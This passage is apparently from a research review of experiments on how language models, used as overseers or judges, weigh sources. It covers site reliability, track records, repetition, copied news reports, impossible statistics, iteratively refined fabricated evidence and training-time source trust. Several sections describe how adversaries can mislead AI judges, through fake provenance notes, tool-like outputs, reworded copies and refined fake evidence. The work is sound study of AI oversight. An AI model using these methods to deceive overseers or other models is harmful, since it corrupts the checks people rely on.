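Some insensitivity to the source is reasonable. A model that is sure of its answer should dismiss a claim three times too high from any source, and a user's report of what a site said is only hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether hearsay explained the insensitivity in GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Some prompts said that the site's statement had been confirmed to appear there through a web search, and others presented the claim as a search result. Neither wording significantly changed source discernment.

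### Misjudging sources

A model could fail to favour reliable sites because it can't identify them, or because it can but doesn't use that information when answering. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert ratings, so they contained some information about reliability but were far from accurate.

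In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 news homepages, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The models agreed with 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's "unreliable" verdicts but with a smaller share of its "reliable" ones. GPT-4o mini disagreed with a third of the "reliable" verdicts.

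The models had the most trouble with medium-credibility outlets. The rating site Media Bias/Fact Check sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility, and the models matched its high and low ratings more than 90% of the time. They disagreed with one another about the medium group. GPT-4o mini called 75% of those outlets unreliable, Llama 66%, and Gemini about half.

The errors also had a political skew. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models were substantially more likely to call right-leaning ones unreliable than centrist or left-leaning ones. "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" were among the homepage words that the models most often gave as reasons for distrusting an outlet. These explanations may not be the real causes, but they are consistent with the models treating political vocabulary as a sign of unreliability. An overseer with this bias would discount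 accurate reports from conservative outlets. The estimated size of the skew assumes that NewsGuard's ratings are correct, and all three models date from 2024.

### Not using the judgment

Learn2Discern used a prompt with instructions to rate a source's reliability and to update more for reliable sources. Even with this prompt, the size of the model's updates had a correlation of only 0.46 with its own reliability ratings and 0.089 with the expert ratings.

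The figure of 0.46 is probably too high. The model sees the claim before it rates the site, so it may rate the site low because the claim looks wrong. If the ratings depended only on the site and entirely determined the updates, the correlation with expert ratings would be about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The observed correlation is half that, which suggests that something other than the site's identity influenced both the ratings and the updates.

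Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking models to treat the problem as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it also made them update too far and abandon more correct answers. Asking whether the original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy precaution, though with a correlation of 0.089, most of the problem remains.

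The same gap between judgment and use appears when models read whole documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, a test of media literacy, had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy tracts. Each document carried a label giving its supposed source. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy documents. The ranges below cover the different sources, and lower is better:

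| Failure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from an untrustworthy document when it has no other | 99–100% | 37–71% | 96–100% | 99–100% |
| Does not give the better document's answer when two conflict | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–7% | 1–28% |
| Includes information from the worse document in a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 24–79% | 41–87% |

Every model could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning classified fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source, but its final summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman observed that the model often identified an unreliable source early in its reasoning but gradually lost track of that assessment.

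When two documents gave different colours for a shirt worn by Colin Powell, Gemini answered that it didn't know, even though it recognised that the Reuters article was the more trustworthy one. The test counts this as an error, but an overseer that abstains does less harm than one that repeats a falsehood.

The models may also have relied on style as much as on the source label. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the conflict test with 413 pairs of real news articles, which resemble each other more closely than an encyclopaedia and a conspiracy tract do. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% to 29%, and Gemini's from 9% to 24%. A forger who imitates the style of a good newspaper would also remove this stylistic cue.

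### Declaring a source's accuracy

Researchers can invent a source and state its track record in the prompt, so the model needs no knowledge of real outlets. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare models with Bayes' rule. Each question has four options. The prompt describes a predictor that is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The predictor's answer follows.

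Under the formula from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, with three equally likely wrong answers, the advice should change the log-odds of the named option by

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero when *r* is 25%, because a predictor with that accuracy is guessing, and negative below 25%. Guo and colleagues ran every question hundreds of times with and without the advice, to measure how much the log-odds actually changed:

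| Declared accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Advice no better than chance multiplied the odds of the named answer by about 5 for Gemma and 15 for Qwen. Both models even moved towards the answer of a predictor that is never right. Qwen's shift was close to Bayes' rule for a predictor with 95% accuracy, but only because its shift varied little with accuracy and happened to match the correct value there. As accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the correct shift in log odds grew by 5.89, while Qwen's grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

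Describing a source's reliability in words had more effect than giving a percentage, but the models still gave too much weight to unreliable sources. A suggestion from "my dog" moved Qwen by 2.40, compared with 3.86 for one from a professor. Both models even moved towards a suggestion by about 0.44 when the prompt attributed it to a malicious actor trying to mislead them. They could move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they were not simply choosing whichever option the prompt mentioned.

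The models' updates had roughly the right form. A given source changed the log-odds by about the same average amount for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, as Bayes' rule requires. But the size of the change depended too little on the source's reliability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the way developers reward models may be a cause. When they trained a small artificial model with equal rewards for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both. Such rewards could therefore produce the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that they did so in Qwen or Gemma.

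These two models have only about two billion parameters, far fewer than anyone would choose for an overseer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also kept the source and the claim fixed while varying the source's stated accuracy, and the models it tested followed the claim more often as the stated accuracy rose. They were especially likely to accept a false claim that looked like the official output of a lookup tool, which an adversary that controls a tool could exploit.

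### Showing a record of past answers

A list of a source's past successes and failures is closer to what an overseer would have than a stated accuracy percentage. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a twenty-week log of river forecasts by two invented villagers, one right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a new forecast from one villager or the other was to be true.

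Under the formula from Huang and colleagues, the better forecaster's claim multiplies the odds by 19/3 and the other's leaves them unchanged. A forecast that starts at even odds should therefore end at about 86% after the better forecaster's claim and 50% after the other's, a gap of 36 points. The gap was 15.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 19.3 for GPT-5, 29.2 for DeepSeek-V3, 29.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Several models gave the track records about as much weight as the formula implies.

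Guan also tested how far a forecaster's record carries over to other kinds of claim. Five of the six models rated claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a fever, 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual causes, such as whether burial-ground spirits caused it, the gap was at most 6 points. Spiritual claims started near zero, which left little room for a difference, but for four of the five models a gap between natural and spiritual claims remained when the prompt made spirits plausible. Limiting a record in this way is sensible, because a source can be reliable on one kind of claim and not on another, but models don't always do it. DeepSeek-V3 rated real-world religious claims 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them.

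Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built a harder test in which two invented sources contradict each other. They tested 13 models on 500 scenarios. One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how much more often the model chose an answer once its source had the better record. In separate prompts, they asked the models which source had the better record.

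By the same formula, the better source's answer is favoured by 4 to 1. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, a model that has to pick one should always pick the better source's, and the swap should change its choice 100% of the time. These are results for seven of the larger models:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
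| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could identify the better source, but only some acted on that judgment. The others responded to different features of the scenario. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations, which is a good reason to change an answer. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 points depending on the order of the text, even though order is not a good reason to change an answer.

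Zhang, Jiang and Lu then tried to increase the effect of the record in three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging those facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout. Designers of an overseer should therefore supply a weighting rule along with the record and test whether the chosen model follows it.

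### Preferences between real outlets

Some models have strong preferences between sources even when they aren't given the sources' track records. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly small, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers showed each model two news stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. The larger models clearly favoured some outlets, and the models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in a similar order. Agreement among several such models is therefore only weak evidence that an outlet is good.

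The preferences persisted with real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, the models chose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Swapping only the outlets' names changed the choices, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. By contrast, the weighting rule succeeded in the Qwen experiments, where the models were told how to use a record rather than just to suppress a preference.

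Khan and colleagues did not measure whether the favoured outlets are more accurate, so the strong preferences they found do not show that the models can identify reliable sources. Some of the preferences make sense. For example, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% for papers on computer vision. But other preferences changed with how the prompt described the same outlet. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models also treated an outlet's age differently when the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date. If a model recognises names by their surface form, it could trust an impostor with a similar name as much as the real outlet.

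### Why the results disagree

Names decided many choices in the experiments by Khan and colleagues but hardly mattered in Learn2Discern, although both used real news outlets. The designs differ in several respects:

| Study | Sources | What the model gives | Effect of the source | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Real sites, one at a time | A new number | Correlation of 0.03 with reliability | GPT-5 |
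| Khan and colleagues | Real outlets, side by side | A choice | Strong in larger models | GPT-4.1 Mini |
| Guo and colleagues | Declared accuracy, one at a time | A choice of four | 7% to 25% of the correct change | About 2 billion parameters |
| Guan | Invented, with both records in view | A rating from 0 to 100 | 15.5 to 41.1 points | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Zhang, Jiang and Lu | Invented, in direct conflict | A choice of two | 0 to 100 points | GPT-6 Sol |

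*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that research on sources has mostly studied which answer a model selects when documents conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), for example, presents models with conflicting but equally plausible facts from sources such as newspapers, governments and social media. This kind of forced choice can exaggerate a preference, because a model that leans slightly towards one source may choose it every time.

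The format doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however. Guan found large effects on a numeric scale, while several models in the epistemic-cue benchmark showed almost none in a forced choice. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-27B. A better record raised its rating by 41.1 points in Guan, but swapping the records changed its forced choice in the benchmark by only 0.7 points. If forced choice exaggerated the effect, the benchmark should have found the larger change.

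Whether the sources are real or invented explains even less of the variation in results. Models showed both strong preferences and near-zero sensitivity with real outlets, and effects from zero to 100 points with invented sources.

Whether the model has both a good and a bad source to compare seems to matter more. Learn2Discern presents one site at a time, while Khan and colleagues present two or three outlets together, and Guan's log includes both forecasters' records. The SMeL Test includes both conditions in one study. GPT-4o answered from fan fiction, 4chan and anonymous tracts at least 99% of the time when it had no alternative, but when a better document contradicted them, it failed to choose that document at most 28% of the time. Part of that difference may come from a general reluctance to answer "I don't know", so the comparison is only suggestive.

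The content of a claim also affects how much influence its source has. In Learn2Discern, the model has already given its own answer and most of the claims are wrong by a factor of two or three, so it can judge them by their content. In the paired-story experiment the content is the same, and in Guan's village the model has no independent knowledge of the river, so the source has more influence. An overseer facing a question it can't check is in much the same position as the model in those two experiments, so Learn2Discern may understate how much sources would influence it.

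These differences cannot explain why results varied within the epistemic-cue benchmark, which gave every model the same scenarios. GPT-6 Sol used the record fully and is the only model in these studies close to the strongest public models of late 2026. GPT-5.4, from the same developer, barely used it, and Qwen3.8-27B ignored it despite being newer than two Qwen models of the same size that used it slightly. The newest model in the tests of real outlets is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and several of those tests used older or much smaller models. They are therefore weak evidence of how well the latest models judge real news sources.

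## Experiments on repetition, copied reports and fabricated statistics

A model that gives more weight to reliable sources is still easy to mislead if an unreliable source can be made to look reliable. Repeating a claim or attaching impressive statistics to it takes almost no effort. In 2026, several research groups tested how much these tactics change language models' answers.

### Repetition against source type

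*Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented things, such as people, buildings and events. The two tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the two values were equally plausible. Each table named an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. The researchers measured how much these source labels changed the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first table.

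The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set a government agency's claim against a social media claim, which they presented in three different ways:

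| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

With either of the first two layouts, all 13 models preferred the social media claim to the government's, and repetition by one user had almost as much effect as agreement from a second user. When the same two users appeared above a single table, the models kept their original preference for the government's claim. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and very little to the number of sources.

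Prompting models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B so that its answers to prompts with a repeated table matched the original model's answers without the repetition. With a prompt about credibility added, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency and a social media user disagreed. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. However, those examples contained only exact repetitions, and the trained model may give too little weight to an independent second source.

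People tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found a similar effect in the one language model they tested, which is now obsolete. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested several models in simulated social media settings and found that the effect of repetition differed between models.

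### Copied news reports

Repeated claims are common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text at different outlets. Their detector compared overlapping five-word sequences and linked 18.9% of the articles to a copy. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many articles' copies. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from papers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but the overall figure was still 18.9% when this text was removed beforehand.

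The researchers then tested whether four models, acting as judges, counted copies as confirmations. Each judge read short reports from invented outlets about an invented person, for example giving the city of the person's birth, and had to call the claim true or false. In some prompts, a note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and should count as one source. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each judge accepted:

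| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies with note | Ten copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that reasoned correctly would accept a claim from three known reprints as often as from one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted it far more often and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims from a single report, but with the note it accepted nothing, not even true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. The note affected Gemini 2.5 Flash less consistently, cutting its acceptance from 100% to 20% with ten copies but only to 79% with three. Without the note,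 the number of copies made little difference to Flash, because it already accepted 93% of the false claims from a single report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed unjustified notes. It accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, but only 36% of them when a note described the three versions as rewrites of one story. Falsely labeling copies as independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance rate. An adversary who controls the provenance labels could therefore more easily get this judge to reject true reports than to accept false ones.

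Llama 3.2 was sensitive to the names of the outlets. It accepted none of the false claims when three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three outlets. Relying on outlet names is dangerous because anyone can invent them.

When claims are about invented people, a judge can rely only on the reports. For false claims that contradicted facts the judges knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%. Knowing the subject therefore gives a judge some protection.

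### Showing the judge one report per chain

Since notes were unreliable, the researchers tried removing the copies before the judge saw them. They simulated a small model that keeps training on the claims the judge accepts from a stream of news reports. Each false claim began with one report, followed by ten verbatim copies. The detector grouped linked copies into a chain, and the judge saw either every report or only the earliest one in each chain.

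| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copied reports reduced acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and of true claims by at most 4.2 points. But Llama 3.2 judged poorly even without the copies. Of the claims it accepted, 41% were false with all reports shown and 33% with one report per chain. Accepting every claim in the stream would have meant that 25% were false.

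The detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies, which sounds high. But each copy it misses looks like a new source, and an attacker needs only one miss to make a single report look like two. If misses are independent, the probability of at least one among ten copies is

$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 0.57$$

A rule that accepted any claim from two apparently separate chains let through 57% of the copied lies. With twenty copies, the probability that the detector misses at least one rises to 81%. To keep that probability below 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of copies. The rule also rejected half the true claims, because each of those had only one original source.

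Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the text detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that measures what share of a report's names, dates, figures and quotations is missing from an earlier report on the same subject. If less than 40% is new, the test flags the later report as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 also added invented details, the test caught 74% of the rewrites.

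In a more realistic trial, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran the detectors on them. Showing one report per chain reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14% for rewrites, and from 67% to 34% for rewrites with invented details. For verbatim copies the share fell from 57% to 9%, but this result is partly circular because the text detector had found the chains that carried those claims. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well.

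These gains were larger than the independence calculation predicts, because the detector's misses clustered in a few sets. In 20 sets of ten plain rewrites, it missed 6% of the copies. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the sets would have contained at least one undetected copy, but only 15% did. Twenty sets from one rewriting model are too few to tell whether misses would also cluster with other attackers' copies.

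The test did badly on ordinary journalism because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It detected only 17% of 63 articles that human journalists had derived from the same source as another report. Checking for shared errors, as Dong and colleagues did with bookstores, might expose some of the rest, but it requires knowing which details are wrong. Filtering gave almost no protection against collusion. When two separate sources agreed on a lie without copying each other, phi4 accepted 62% of the lies before filtering and 61% after.

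### When later reports add something

Keeping one report per chain makes sense if the others add nothing, as with a reprint. But two journalists who interview the same witness can each correct some of the other's mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the effect of having a model count each source only once in such cases.

They constructed yes-or-no questions with two sources, each of which produced three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. Suppose the starting odds are even and one source's three reports agree. The right probability for their answer is then

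- 86% if the reports' errors are independent,
- 74% if their correlation is 0.3,
- 69% if it is 0.6,
- 65% if the reports are pure copies, the same as for one report.

The researchers told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. The rule itself produces almost exactly this much error, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost accuracy with the instruction when the reports were independent and gained about the same amount when they were pure copies.

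The best recent models can therefore weigh dependent reports well when the prompt states how reliable and how dependent they are, but an overseer would usually have to estimate both. If it has only a rough idea of the dependence, always counting each source once protects it against copies but discards real evidence.

### Impossible statistics

A source can also look reliable by describing a careful method and giving precise numbers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice when those numbers are impossible. They ran over a million trials on six models. Each trial was set in a workplace chat, where a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model had to produce its own estimate.

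Only the analyst's message varied in presentation. It could be a bare claim, a sensible description of the method, or the same description with valid or impossible statistics. Two other versions used technical jargon that did not fit the task. In the retention scenario, the valid message reported 75% retention among 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The impossible message gave an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require a sample of about eight million accounts.

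Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate equals the average of the other sources, to 1, where it equals the analyst's figure. A sensible method greatly raised the analyst's influence when the other three sources disagreed, while inappropriate jargon hardly raised it. Adding valid statistics to the sensible method raised the analyst's influence further, and adding impossible statistics, which should have had no effect, produced about 74% of that further increase.

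The researchers also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the statistics. All six models named the specific flaw in the retention figures at least 95% of the time. For disease prevalence, where the analyst reported a correlation too high for such noisy data, five models named the flaw in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. No model named the flaw in the advertising figures more than 23% of the time, as noticing it requires knowing a particular statistical test. The 74% average therefore includes many cases in which the models probably did not detect that anything was wrong.

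The separate scenarios give a more mixed picture than the average. The table shows the analyst's share of all four sources' influence, where equal influence would be 25%:

| Model | Retention: no statistics | Valid | Impossible | Prevalence: no statistics | Valid | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
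| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

On retention, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave essentially no weight to the impossible statistics. On disease prevalence, the impossible correlation influenced every model more than the valid one did, although most could identify the flaw when shown the message alone. The prevalence results are the stronger evidence that models fail to apply their ability to identify such flaws.

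The models' written reasoning shows the same failure. On retention, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight. It settled on a retention rate of 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the others' average of about 82%.

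#### Evidence from inside the models

Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, using Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. The probes scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo at distinguishing sensible methods from inappropriate ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.52 and 0.56 at distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones. When the models were given only the analyst's message, the scores for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88, though these also give credit to probes that separated the two groups but swapped their labels.

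The information about validity was therefore readable by a probe when the model reviewed one message and almost unreadable when it combined four. Other tests in Qwen traced the analyst's influence to the text describing the method, and found nearly identical patterns for valid and impossible numbers. These results fit the models' behaviour, but they don't prove that the information had disappeared, because a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

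#### Prompts that ask for checking

Asking the models to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. Asking them to verify each source's statistics reduced the influence of impossible statistics in several models, but in Sonnet 4.5, OLMo and GPT-5.4 it reduced the influence of valid ones by about as much. The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the kinds of flaw they had planted, which a real user could not do without knowing the flaws in advance. They conclude that even the checklist made the models more sceptical in general, not just of the flawed sources.

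Their own figures are somewhat more encouraging. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28 in Opus 4.5, while that of valid statistics fell from 0.68 to 0.50. In GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones from 0.58 to 0.54. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, although in Qwen and OLMo the influence of both increased. A precise checklist can therefore make models discount impossible statistics more than valid ones, but it did not do so reliably, and valid statistics often lost influence too.

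An overseer could instead review each source separately before combining them, since the models detected flaws best in isolation. But all six models also criticised every valid claim when they acted as reviewers. The overseer would therefore reject everything unless it could tell fatal flaws from routine complaints.

### Fabricated evidence

Impossible statistics at least contain a flaw that a model could find. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, studied fabricated evidence with no obvious flaw. They used GPT-4.1 to write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty, and to invent supporting evidence in three steps:

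1. Draft three social media comments that imply the claim is true.
2. Review each comment and explain why it might not be authentic.
3. Rewrite the comment to answer the criticism, then return to step 2.

For the claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones, the first draft was a comment from someone surprised to learn this. After three rounds, it was a report that Chile's national television station had interviewed local astronomers about the danger. The process invented better sources as well as better arguments, since the share of evidence naming one of five well-known news organisations rose from 0.8% to 26.5% over those rounds.

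Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or below counted as correctly rejecting it. On the hardest claims, the accuracy of four of the models changed as follows:

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 99.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.9% | 93.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.6% | 98.0% | 25.8% |

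Across all models tested, accuracy on the hardest claims fell by 43.8% to 82.5% of its original level, and belief scores for false claims rose by 93.0% on average. The first drafts had little effect and sometimes made models more sceptical. More capable models were not clearly harder to mislead. Qwen-turbo's average belief in the hardest claims was 4.05 with its reasoning mode on and 3.36 with it off.

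Some of this loss is hard to call a mistake, because the prompt asked models to judge the claim from the evidence provided and they could not look anything up. Misinformation experts who read a sample of the evidence rated 89.5% of it as at least moderately credible. If a national broadcaster had interviewed astronomers about the danger, it would be reasonable to believe the claim somewhat more. The easiest claims are better evidence of a failure, because the models could usually reject them from their own knowledge. GPT-5 correctly rejected 99.6% of these without evidence, but only 63.0% after three rounds of refinement.

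Wan and colleagues also tested a defence in which another model describes how the evidence might influence readers and adds a warning. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's average belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. However, the instructions told GPT-4.1 to add a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, so good evidence for a true claim would also trigger one. All 4,800 claims were false, so the experiment could not show whether the warnings made models reject true claims as well.

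### Knowledge that models do not use

In most of these experiments, models had relevant information but did not act on it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 were given a note stating that the reports were reprints, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an interval was suspicious but then relied on it. Learn2Discern similarly found that models' ratings of news sites had only a limited effect on their answers. The fabricated evidence is a partial exception, because the models may not have known enough about the difficult claims to detect it.

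Kawada and Kellis offer some evidence about the cause. In a Llama model, they could read from its internal activity whether it had judged a proposed answer to be valid, but altering that signal left its decision effectively unchanged. The same kind of alteration did change a Gemma model's decision. Across models, correctly rejecting a proposed answer affected the final answer most where checking took the least work. The gap between checking an answer and using the result therefore varies between models, which is consistent with the near-perfect answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on dependent reports. Those two are also much newer than the models in the other experiments, so the failures may be less severe in current systems.

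In every experiment, the researchers supplied the sources. They knew which reports were copies and which statistics were impossible because they had made or selected the copies and inserted the flaws. This lets them measure how a model responds to given evidence, but it leaves out most of an overseer's work. An overseer would have to discover for itself that ten articles came from one press release, often without a credit line, and it would not know in advance whether any of its sources were lying. Even in the trial with real news articles, the judge read only the outlet's name and the inserted claim. The experiments also cannot show how often a model in ordinary use would meet such evidence, because the researchers chose how much to include.

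## Experiments on teaching models to use a source's record

The experiments described so far tested models as their developers had trained them. Many of those models could identify the source with the better record but did not use that record when they answered, so the obvious remedy is to train them to use it. During training, a model can see a source's claims alongside text that confirms or contradicts them, and come to absorb later claims more readily from sources whose earlier claims were confirmed. A model can also read a source's record in its prompt and use it to answer a new question. Researchers have had some success with both approaches, though mostly with sources that were almost always right or almost always wrong.

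### Absorbing one source more than another

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports the main experiment on learning during training. A language model learns by predicting text, and a Wikipedia article is likely to help it predict other documents more than a post on the message board 4chan does. The researchers asked whether this difference affects how much a model learns from each source's next statement.

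They used a version of the open model Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. Each person had a random alias, such as *xyz* for Cleopatra. Short definitions linked each alias to a name, and each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random six-character strings that stood for two sources. The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag always contradicted them.
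2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions about them.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every new definition were true. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. Since the tags were random strings, the model can only have learned to distinguish them in the first stage. The second stage didn't reward it for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

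Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training, with no algorithm designed for the purpose, changed how the model learned from later text. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of those questions right overall.

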